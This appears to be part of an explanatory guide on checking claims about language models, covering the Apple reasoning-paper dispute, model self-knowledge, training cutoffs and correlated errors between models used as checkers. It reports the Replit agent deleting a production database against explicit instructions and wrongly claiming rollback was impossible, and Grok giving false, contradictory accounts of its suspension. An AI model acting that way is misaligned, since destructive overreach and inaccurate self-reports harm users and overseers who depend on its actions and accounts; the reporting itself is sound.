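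But Shojaee and colleagues at Apple did not deny that the models know the method. They put it in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The two results are compatible, because a model can write down the procedure but can't reliably carry it out by itself for hundreds of steps.

Whether that is a failure of reasoning depends partly on what "reasoning" means. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a more careful critique of the Apple paper, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. In passages that The Decoder quotes, Chan argues that a language model with a simple code interpreter certainly can do such tasks, and asks why anyone should judge the model without one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT include a code interpreter.

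*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) supports Chan on the practical point. It tested two leading models on circuit problems that require many exact steps. On the longest ones, the models got 1% right without tools and 88% when they could run code. So someone who wants to know what an AI product can do should test it with its tools. Apple's paper was about what the models do without tools, and its test was reasonable for that question.

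### Later tests of the collapse

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and again found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain length. GPT-5 Pro can handle 400,000 tokens at once, and a ten-disk solution at 10 tokens per move would take up less than 3% of that. The study attributes the collapse to models losing track of the puzzle's state.

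*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also questions Apple's interpretation. The researchers asked language models for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle and labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, but the curve fitted a model in which small random errors add up. The researchers take this as evidence that reasoning itself did not fail.

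Lawsen had mentioned a simple form of this idea, in which a model that gets each token right with probability p gets T tokens right in a row with probability pᵀ. For 10,000 tokens, an accuracy of 99.99% per token gives a 37% chance of a perfect answer, while 99.9% gives less than 0.005%. Lawsen rejected the argument because it assumes that models can't recognise their limits and adapt. Rejecting it was probably a mistake, since accumulating errors explain the illegal moves better than a decision to stop does.

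A constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's figures either. If the first mistake comes at around move 50, each move is right about 98% of the time. At that rate, a model would finish the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, in only 53% of its attempts (0.98³¹), yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always finished it. The error rate per move must therefore rise on larger puzzles. The errors also aren't just a result of the model picking tokens at random. When Shojaee and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1 to choose the most likely token every time, it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine.

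*LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and asks it for each move and the resulting position. When the model fails, researchers can see whether it chose the wrong move or lost track of where the disks were.

Apple's measurements have held up fairly well for the Tower of Hanoi but less well for River Crossing. Its claim about fundamental barriers to reasoning is much weaker. A model that makes a mistake somewhere in several hundred steps, but can write a program that gets them all right, has a real limitation, though a narrower one than "fundamental barriers" suggests.

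### Who found which flaw

The reply identified a real flaw in Apple's paper and claimed another that was false, but its notes suggest that these were not simply Claude's work. According to the contribution statement, Lawsen had the idea, ran the experiments and noticed the River Crossing mistake, while Claude did most of the writing. Lawsen thought Claude deserved to be first author, but removed its name because the preprint site does not allow AI authors.

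The worst part of the token argument came from a person who read the draft before publication. Claude's draft had counted the list of moves once, but this reader suggested that models had to repeat the list, which led to the formula that Apple's results contradict. The acknowledgements also thank several other people and two more models, o3 and Gemini 2.5, for comments, but none of them prevented the error.

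The case is therefore poor evidence of how well a model can review a paper. Systematic tests of models as reviewers measure this better. The case does show that a text written largely by a model can present a real flaw and a false one with equal confidence. A reader cannot tell from the reply's style that the River Crossing objection is correct and the token formula is wrong. Claude was also not neutral, since its own developer had made one of the models it was defending.

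The reply's reference list contains another error. The entry for Apple's paper, which the reply sets out to rebut, has the right title and authors but the identifier of the paper that introduced DeepSeek-R1. The revised version still contains the error. It is unknown whether Claude or Lawsen introduced it.

### How the reply spread

Lawsen later said that the reply was a joke. The Decoder reports that he described it as full of errors and found it "kind of scary" to watch it go viral. In his account, quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, an AI researcher told him that they regularly review conference submissions of about this quality. He had meant the reply as obvious satire, but it was apparently indistinguishable from work that people were trying to pass off as legitimate, and he then realised that he had "messed up".

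The revised version doesn't read much like a joke. It answers critics, corrects the formula and defends its conclusion. Lawsen may have started out joking and then felt obliged to fix a paper that people were taking seriously. Readers had no easy way to tell whether he was joking.

Some of them passed on the false objection along with the true one. On 16 June the technology site Fudzilla (2025) praised the reply for its "surgical precision" and said Apple had overlooked the models' token budgets. Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025) quotes the abstract of a third paper, "The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", which calls the critique by "Opus and Lawsen" compelling and lists both token limits and unsolvable puzzles as flaws in Apple's experiments. Multiplying the 255 moves needed for eight disks by 10 tokens per move would have shown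 that the token limit could not explain a failure at that size.

Others rejected the whole reply once they knew how Lawsen had written it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called it "an error-ridden joke" (*Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*) and concluded that Apple's paper was still basically correct. Marcus was right about the mathematical errors, but he does not mention in his post the impossible River Crossing puzzles, which Apple later removed.

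## Asking a model about itself or about newer models

A reader who doubts the invented claim about Corvid 2 could ask Corvid 2 how often it gets Danish tax questions wrong. It would probably answer, but it has no record of its test results. Brandt and Osei tested it after its training ended, and a model has no access to past conversations unless the product stores them and adds them to its input.

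The answer therefore has to come from somewhere else. The training data contain a lot of text about language models, but most of it describes older ones. The company may have described the model in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the product adds before the user's first message. A search may turn up what other people have written about the model. Otherwise the model produces something plausible, as it does when it invents a reference. A reader usually can't tell where the answer came from.

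xAI's model Grok 4 had trouble when asked for its surname. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model has no surname, so it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Claude's descriptions of its inner life seem to draw partly on fiction. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told Scientific American that the model's representation of itself draws on science-fiction archetypes.

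Models can also be wrong about how they reached an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method schools teach.

### Grok's explanations of its suspension

On 11 August 2025, the social network X suspended Grok's account for less than half an hour. When users asked Grok why, its answers included the following:

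- It had made inappropriate posts, which xAI had since removed.
- It had stated that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza.
- It had quoted US statistics on homicide rates by race, and many users had reported the post.
- The cause might have been bugs or mass reports.
- It had not been suspended, and the rumour was "likely misinformation".

Gizmodo collected the first two answers and the denial, and BOOM found the other two in French and Portuguese posts. Grok gave an AFP reporter a longer account, in which a July update had loosened its filters and its blunter replies had triggered hate speech flags.

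The denial was false, and the other answers can't all be the full explanation. According to *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025), an AFP report carried by Dawn, there was no official explanation. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He had an interest in playing the incident down, but he was probably right on the second point, because Grok didn't make the decision and would have had no information about it unless someone put it in the input or a search found it.

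The contradictions became apparent only because many people asked the same question. Someone who asked once would have received a single, confident answer. A user can easily test an answer by asking again in different words or in another language. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but consistent answers may just repeat the same mistake.

Grok also told AFP that "Musk and xAI are censoring me". A few months earlier, when the AI expert David Caswell asked who might have tampered with its system prompt, it named Musk as the "most likely" culprit. Grok was probably drawing on what people had already written about Musk, so these answers don't merit the extra weight one might give an employee who accuses their boss and may have seen something.

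News reports can also present a chatbot's guess about itself as a company's statement. Gizmodo seems to report that X blamed "inappropriate posts", but the only statement it quotes with those words is from Grok.

### The Replit agent and the deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted a live database even though Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

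Lemkin wanted to know whether he could get the data back. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit had assured him that its rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, did not work on databases. It had also told him that it had destroyed every version of the database. Both statements were wrong, and the rollback worked. (Fortune writes that he recovered the data "manually", which may just mean that he started the rollback himself.)

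According to Replit's own quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, a rollback also reverses database changes. The agent was therefore wrong about a basic feature of the product it was part of. Its answer may have been a guess based on software in general, since undoing changes to a program's code often leaves its database unchanged.

The agent also wrote a confession, widely quoted in news reports, that it had run commands without authorisation, ignored explicit instructions and panicked when some queries came back empty. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data, and Lemkin could compare its actions with his instructions. But the only evidence that it panicked is its own account. The model may have written that it panicked because a person might explain such a mistake that way.

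Lemkin told Fortune afterwards that all AI models "lie" and that he should have challenged what the agent told him. A wrong guess would explain the statement about the rollback just as well as a lie, but he is right that he should have challenged it. An agent's report that it has deleted, tested or fixed something is a claim to check against the logs, the files or the documentation.

### How well models know what they know

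Researchers can test a model's self-knowledge directly by asking it a question and also asking whether it knows the answer. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,226 US financial facts from 1999 to 2026, such as the inflation rate in June 2023 or Intel's share price at the end of a given month. In one version of each question, the model chose among three or four answers. In another, each answer appeared twice, once with a statement that the model knew the answer and once with a statement that it was guessing.

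Qian and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,340 facts, after excluding the numerical questions that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Guessing would score about 27% on these facts.

| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
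| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The two Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but did little better than chance. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest with a 27% chance of being right, it will get k + 0.27(1 − k) of them right. By this estimate, Qwen3-8B knew about 12% of the facts. It was right 38% of the time when it claimed to know a fact and 31% when it didn't, so its claims were almost useless as a guide to its accuracy. Both models are small, however, and most people use much larger ones.

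Qian and colleagues conclude that GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o know more than they claim to. The table exaggerates this gap, because it shows accuracy on 1,340 selected facts but claims on all 2,226, and because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Judging by a breakdown in the paper, GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the selected facts; after allowing for guessing, it knew roughly 67%. The corresponding figures were about 36% and 37% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 29% and 32% for GPT-4o. So only GPT-5 clearly understated its knowledge.

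A model's admission of ignorance is hard to interpret. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a chatbot's low confidence as a good sign that its answer can't be trusted. That fits GPT-4o and Llama, which did only slightly better than chance on facts they did not claim to know. But GPT-5 got 61% of such facts right. For example, it answered that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct figure, $55.51.

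A model's claims about what it knows also depend on its instructions. When Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict each value, it claimed to already know the outcome 39% of the time. When they added an instruction to answer as if it were the month before, that rate fell to 1%, but accuracy hardly changed (76% without the instruction and 75% with it). A company's system prompt could presumably also change how often a model claims to know something without much effect on its accuracy.

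### Experiments in which models report internal states

There is some evidence that models can report on themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models could detect a change in their own internal activity. The main experiment worked like this:

1. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters.
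2. He added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation.
3. He asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, noticed and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even with the pattern at the most effective strength and place in the model. It rarely if ever reported an injected thought when there was none. Its correct answers are hard to explain as imitation of training text, because nothing in the conversation revealed the concept. But Lindsey warns that the model may make up other details in its answers.

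*Looking Inward* (Binder and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could be trained to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even though the second had been trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Models showed this advantage on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

Neither result helps much with the questions that fact-checkers ask. Lindsey's experiment concerns the model's state while it is answering. A model's training cutoff, its score on an exam and the reason for its suspension are facts about the outside world, which introspection would not reveal. Self-prediction is more relevant, but anyone who wants to know how Corvid 2 handles tax questions can give it some and mark the answers.

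### Whether models favour their developers

A company's instructions can bias a model's answers about that company or its owner. In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation (Fortune, 2025). Igor Babuschkin of xAI said an employee had made the change without asking anyone and that the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out.

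Users could find this instruction because xAI let them read its system prompts. If a company keeps its prompt secret, a user who asks about the company may get an answer based on filtered sources and have no way of knowing it. Training can also introduce a bias, which would not show up in any prompt.

DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kran and colleagues, tests chatbots for six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One is brand bias, where a chatbot favours its developer's products, for instance when asked to compare chatbots. Other language models judge the answers, so the result depends partly on whether the judges are neutral. DarkBench is useful for finding promotional answers, but these are not necessarily false, and a neutrally worded answer can still give a false figure about the developer's products.

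The mixed results of Finke and Casper and of *Value Leakage* suggest that this bias is real but uneven. It is probably a smaller problem for fact-checking than ignorance, because even an entirely neutral model can't be relied on to know the facts about its maker's latest product.

### Self-declared training cutoffs

A model's knowledge of newer models depends on its training cutoff, so asking the model for its cutoff date is an obvious precaution. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) compared the dates models gave with those their developers published and with their own measurement. For their own measurement, they asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and told it to answer "I don't know" if it didn't know. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates at which the scores dropped sharply.

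| Model | Model's own answer | Developer's date | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | late 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

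Developers had published a cutoff for 23 of the models in the study. Of these models, 17 wrongly gave an earlier date, six gave the same date as their developer, and none gave a later one.

One likely reason is that training data contain more about older models than about the one in training. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, the cutoff of GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT. Two models from other developers, OpenChat 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also gave that date, though Gemini gave 2023 as well. Pęzik and colleagues suggest another possible explanation for GPT-OSS-120B's answer, which is that OpenAI trained it to be cautious about what it claims to know.

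The developer's stated cutoff date is a better guide, but it can be later than the point where the model's knowledge starts to decline. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, almost two years before its official cutoff, and then to 0.05 in December 2024. After that, it declined to answer 95% of the questions. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.19 after its measured cutoff but declined only 32% of the questions, so it kept giving answers that were mostly wrong.

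For Llama-3.3-70B, Qian and colleagues found an even larger gap. Both Meta and the model itself give December 2023 as the cutoff, but the model's accuracy on financial facts fell to near chance after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before that cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues put the last drop for the same model in September 2023. The subject matter probably explains most of the difference, since many websites repeat a major news story but few repeat a share's exact month-end price. A model's knowledge ends at different times for different subjects. Few websites may repeat specialised facts about language models, such as benchmark scores, so a model's knowledge of them may also end earlier than its knowledge of major news.

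### Fact-checking claims from after the cutoff

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested how models check claims that are too recent for them. Seven models judged true and false claims, many of them from fact-checking websites, and could answer "unknown". The study compared the results for claims from before 2024 with those for claims from 2025.

All seven models did worse on the recent claims. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, fell from 70 to 49 out of 100. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth fell from 0.41 to −0.02, which is no better than guessing. It answered "unknown" 29% of the time, up from 8%, but still gave a verdict on most claims. The F1 score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest of the seven, fell only from 73 to 64.

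Some of this decline may be unrelated to the cutoff. Yang and colleagues used the same dates for every model rather than each model's own cutoff. The two sets of claims may also differ in difficulty. The full collection includes general knowledge, such as the most common eye colour, as well as rumours and news. The models were much better at judging general knowledge than news events, and the older set probably contained more general knowledge.

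Web search helped a lot, but the published figures overstate the improvement. GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 65 to 84 with search, but to save money, Yang and colleagues repeated only the questions that the model had first got wrong. Misleading search results can also turn right answers into wrong ones, which this test couldn't detect. Search corrected 53% of GPT-4o's errors, but its effect on the correct answers is unknown.

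### A true claim that expired

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

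Suppose that in December 2026 someone asks a chatbot to check the claim "AI agents can do only 2.5% of real freelance projects". The chatbot has no web search, and its training data end in early 2026. If it learned about the Remote Labor Index in training, it will probably confirm the claim and cite Mazeika and colleagues. A reader who checks the citation will find the figure in the paper, but the claim is about what agents can do now, and it is no longer true.

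The same chatbot might reject a claim that an agent now succeeds on 41% of the projects, because that rate is more than 16 times the one it learned in training. For the same reason, models can flag genuine recent papers as false.

Search makes the newer figure available, but the user may still have to ask for it. Searching for the old claim's wording is likely to bring up pages that repeat 2.5%, and a model may treat them as confirmation. It is better to search for the latest results on the index and check the date of each.

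Stating the claim exactly avoids most of the problem, because it is still true that the best agent tested in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. The new 41% figure needs to be worded just as exactly. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21% in Anthropic's own comparison, so "AI agents can do 41% of freelance projects" was already too broad on the day the result came out.

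## When a second model agrees with the first

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer may ask another company's chatbot the same question. If both learned the same outdated figure, such as the 2.5% success rate on freelance projects, both will probably repeat it, and their matching answers will trace back to a single paper.

How much the second answer adds depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

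### What shared errors do to a check

Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims and 200 of them (20%) are false. A second model checks them and passes 90% of the true claims, which is 720, and 20% of the false ones, which is 40. Of the 760 claims that pass, 40 are false, or 5.3%.

This assumes that the checker rejects most of the writer's false claims. If the two models learned from the same web pages, the checker may pass many of them. Suppose that shared errors make it pass 60% of the false claims instead of 20%. Then a reader who trusts the checker accepts 120 false claims instead of 40, along with the 720 true ones, and 14.3% of the accepted claims are false.

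In general, the share of passed claims that are false is

bf / (bf + (1 − b)t)

where b is the base rate, f is the share of false claims that pass and t is the share of true claims that pass.

Suppose we add a second checker with the same rates and keep only the claims that both pass. If the checkers' errors are independent, one is just as likely to pass a false claim whether or not the other did. If their errors are identical, they give the same verdict on every claim. The table shows the share of passed claims that are false.

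| Check | Each checker passes 20% of false claims | Each checker passes 60% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 5.3% | 14.3% |
| Two checkers, independent errors | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| Two checkers, identical errors | 5.3% | 14.3% |

If each checker passes 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, only 8 of the 200 false claims get past both (0.2 × 0.2 × 200), but 72 more true claims fail than with one checker. If their errors are identical, the second checker agrees with the first every time but doesn't change the results.

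The 10.0% figure is probably optimistic. If both checkers pass 60% of the false claims because they share errors with the writer, they are likely to share errors with each other too. Most real pairs of models fall somewhere between the two extremes. The result depends on how many of the false claims that got past one checker also get past the other. If that share is 60%, for example, 24 of the original 40 false claims remain, and 3.6% of the passed claims are false.

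### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared error by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It left out questions that either model got right because two good models agree on most questions by both being right.

Kim and colleagues' largest dataset came from a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a site where developers share models. It held the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard where 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random picking. The researchers also had 20 models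 rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and found that the models tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

Two models on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers who found this knew of no public statement that the models are related. Someone who used one to check the other would have had no way of knowing that they had learned almost nothing from the check.

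Choosing a second model from a different developer does little to ensure that its errors will differ from the first model's. On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only about two percentage points more often if they came from the same company than if they were equally accurate models from different companies. Accuracy had a much larger effect. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they gave the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. On the HuggingFace data, the effects were closer in size. Sharing a company added about seven points, sharing a basic design about eight, and the same increase in accuracy about five. Using another company's model may reduce favouritism towards the first company, but it does less about mistakes that are common to models across the industry.

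Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that they call CAPA. It covers all the questions, including those the models got right, and subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the given accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, for a total of 65.3%. If they actually give the same answer 75% of the time, CAPA is about 0.28. A score of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they always agree. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option,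 so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

The two studies support each other but are not independent, because Goel and colleagues took their 130 models from the same HuggingFace leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used. Some of the trend could also come from faulty answer keys. When the key is wrong, two models that both choose the correct option are counted as making the same mistake, which happens more often with accurate models. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so neither study can confirm whether the trend has continued and today's models share more of their errors.

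### Yes-or-no questions hide disagreement

These findings seem to conflict with Naser's audit, in which titles that several models gave were usually real. But a model can invent so many different titles that two models rarely invent the same one, which makes a shared title likely to be real. When checkers can answer only "true" or "false", two that misjudge the same claim always agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

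It therefore helps to ask open questions. Two models that are guessing may both say yes to "Did Corvid 2 get a third of the tax questions wrong?", but they are more likely to give different answers to "What share of the tax questions did Corvid 2 get wrong?" But if both models learned the same outdated figure, as in the freelance example, they will give the same answer however the reader words the question.

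### Models that favour their own answers

Work from 2024, including a paper by Panickssery and others, found that language models judging texts favour their own. Several leaderboards that use a model as judge therefore leave that model out of the ranking. Goel and colleagues tested whether leaving it out is enough to prevent this bias, and it doesn't seem to be.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 hard exam questions. The judges saw no answer key, so they had to rely on what they knew, like a chatbot that checks a claim without searching. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The link was weaker but remained after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

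In one case, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama got 51%. If Qwen2.5-72B passed 90% of the right answers, as in the calculation above, it must have passed about 58% of the smaller model's wrong answers and 43% of Llama's. These estimates are rough, because a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions can differ from its accuracy in free text, but they suggest that a checker could plausibly pass 60% of false claims.

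A model can favour its own answers simply because it makes the same errors when judging as when answering. If it has learned something false, it will tend to state it when asked a question and mark it correct when asked to judge. Kim and colleagues found the same mechanism on Helm, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. An older model is therefore a poor checker of a newer one, since it will reject some true claims that it doesn't know.

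### Judging research proposals

There is no answer key for judging how good a study is, and models do much worse at this than at exam questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested whether models can tell strong proposals for AI safety research from weak ones.

The researchers built the test in four stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for.
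2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and used no proposal in more than ten pairs.

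This left 92 pairs. The models had to identify which proposal in each pair the researcher had preferred. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated the accuracy of human experts at 77% by comparing the chosen researcher's preferences with scores from two others who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

Even the 60% may be partly luck. On 92 pairs, tossing a coin would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and the best of 19 coin-tossers would often score near 60%. The pairs also reuse the same 50 proposals, which makes the results noisier. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored one proposal at a time, which suggests some real ability. The other 18 models did no better than chance, within the margin of error.

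Two weaknesses explain part of the poor results. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its preferred one by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question behind it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. If several models share a weakness like this, their agreement may reflect that weakness rather than the quality of the research.

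The human figure measures agreement between experts, not whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote out little reasoning and could not search the web. The ten-minute figure follows from the published schedule, so both experts and models might do better with more time.

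An earlier project, *TastyBench*, avoided relying on expert opinion by asking models which papers would gain citations fastest. The models did badly at that too, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

TASTE concerns proposals, and a finished study gives a judge more information. But if two models agree that a study of a language model is well designed, their agreement is still weak evidence that it is.

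### Finding errors in published papers

The best evidence for using models to check AI research comes from a narrower task. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a tool that checks only for objective errors, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between a paper's text and its tables. It does not assess novelty, importance, experimental design or writing quality.

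The tool uses GPT-5 to list possible errors in a paper. A separate request to GPT-5 then checks each one and removes those that look like false alarms. The researchers ran the tool on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. It flagged an average of 4.7 errors per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

Bianchi and colleagues themselves checked all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%, or roughly one false alarm per paper. Most of the confirmed errors were minor. For example, a robotics paper gave 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. But some were serious. A paper on optimal control divided by a probability density in a case where that is not allowed, which invalidated three of its four main theoretical results.

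To measure recall, the share of actual errors that the tool finds, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers they had helped to write. The tool found 60% of the planted errors. The table shows recall for each type of error and that type's share of the errors flagged in the 2,500 papers.

| Type of error | Recall on planted errors | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and formulas | 66.7% | 54.0% |
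| Tables and figures | 61.9% | 9.3% |
| Text | 55.9% | 31.4% |
| Cross-references | 53.8% | 5.3% |

These figures support using a model to find errors, but not to certify that a paper has none. About five in six flags are correct, but the tool missed 40% of the planted errors, so a paper with no flags may still contain some. Real errors may also be harder to find than planted ones, because the authors and peer reviewers have already missed them.

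The precision figure has weaknesses too. The people who confirmed the errors had built the tool, and apparently they read its explanation before deciding. They chose the 60 papers from those in which the tool had flagged at least one potentially serious error, so precision may differ in other papers. The check that removes false alarms uses the same model that raised them. This check may well help, since judging one objection is easier than searching a whole paper, but Bianchi and colleagues don't report how many flags it removed or how many of those were real errors.

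Objective errors suit this method because a person can confirm them without trusting the model. The tool gives the location and the reason, and the reader can redo the sum, compare the table with the text or look for a counterexample. In a paper on graph neural networks, the tool flagged a step in the proof that different graphs always get different representations. The human reviewer then constructed two small graphs with the same representation, which showed that the theorem itself was false, whether or not GPT-5 was reliable. Anyone could likewise confirm from the rules that the impossible puzzles in Apple's reasoning paper had no solution.

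False alarms were also fairly easy to recognise. Many came from the software that converts PDFs to text, which in one case dropped a square root sign and made a correct formula look wrong. Others came from unusual notation, as when a paper used z for what researchers usually call p.

The tool was less reliable when a decision required judgement. Of the 263 confirmed errors, the human reviewers considered 86 potentially serious, but GPT-5 had classed 24 of those as minor. The reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other about how serious an error was.

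Checking a paper against outside facts takes more care than finding contradictions within it. The tool correctly flagged a paper's claim that a dataset had 30 million entries, when it had about 0.3 million. The tool had no web search, so the correct size must have come from its training data. That worked for a paper from 2018, but for a claim about a model released last month, relying on training data could lead the tool to flag a correct figure as an error.

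### Combining what several models find

Models have become better at finding planted errors, though the tests differ too much for a precise comparison. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early experiment by Liu and Shah, who put one error into each of 13 computer science papers. Models found seven of the errors.

In a November 2026 test, Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*). The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93.

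The strongest reason to use more than one model is that the systems found partly different errors. The others caught 22 that the best one had missed. This gain came from combining their objections, not from counting how many systems agreed. A reader who acted only on errors that every system found would have caught at most 30.

Combining objections from several systems also adds up their false alarms, which Litvak did not count. If each system raised about one false alarm per paper, as Bianchi and colleagues' tool did, a reader would have a handful to rule out. That is manageable for one important paper but slow for a long list.

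In all seven errors that no system found, Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of changing it. That looks like a shared blind spot rather than bad luck. It matters for claims about language models because Gringras and Salahshoor found that papers testing these models often leave out the date or the settings. Several models could read such a paper and raise no objection, so it is safer to ask each one directly which model the researchers tested, when, and with what settings.

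## Invented sources that return as evidence

Searching for a source is usually a better check than asking a second model, which may share the first one's errors. But a search can turn up evidence that a model produced. The invented reference to Brandt and Keller, for example, could end up on a website or in a published paper. If a researcher cites it in a paper, an academic search engine may create an entry for it from the reference list, and a later search will seem to confirm that the work exists.

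Nobody seems to have followed a single reference all the way round this loop, but there is evidence for each part of it.

### Invented references in 2.5 million papers

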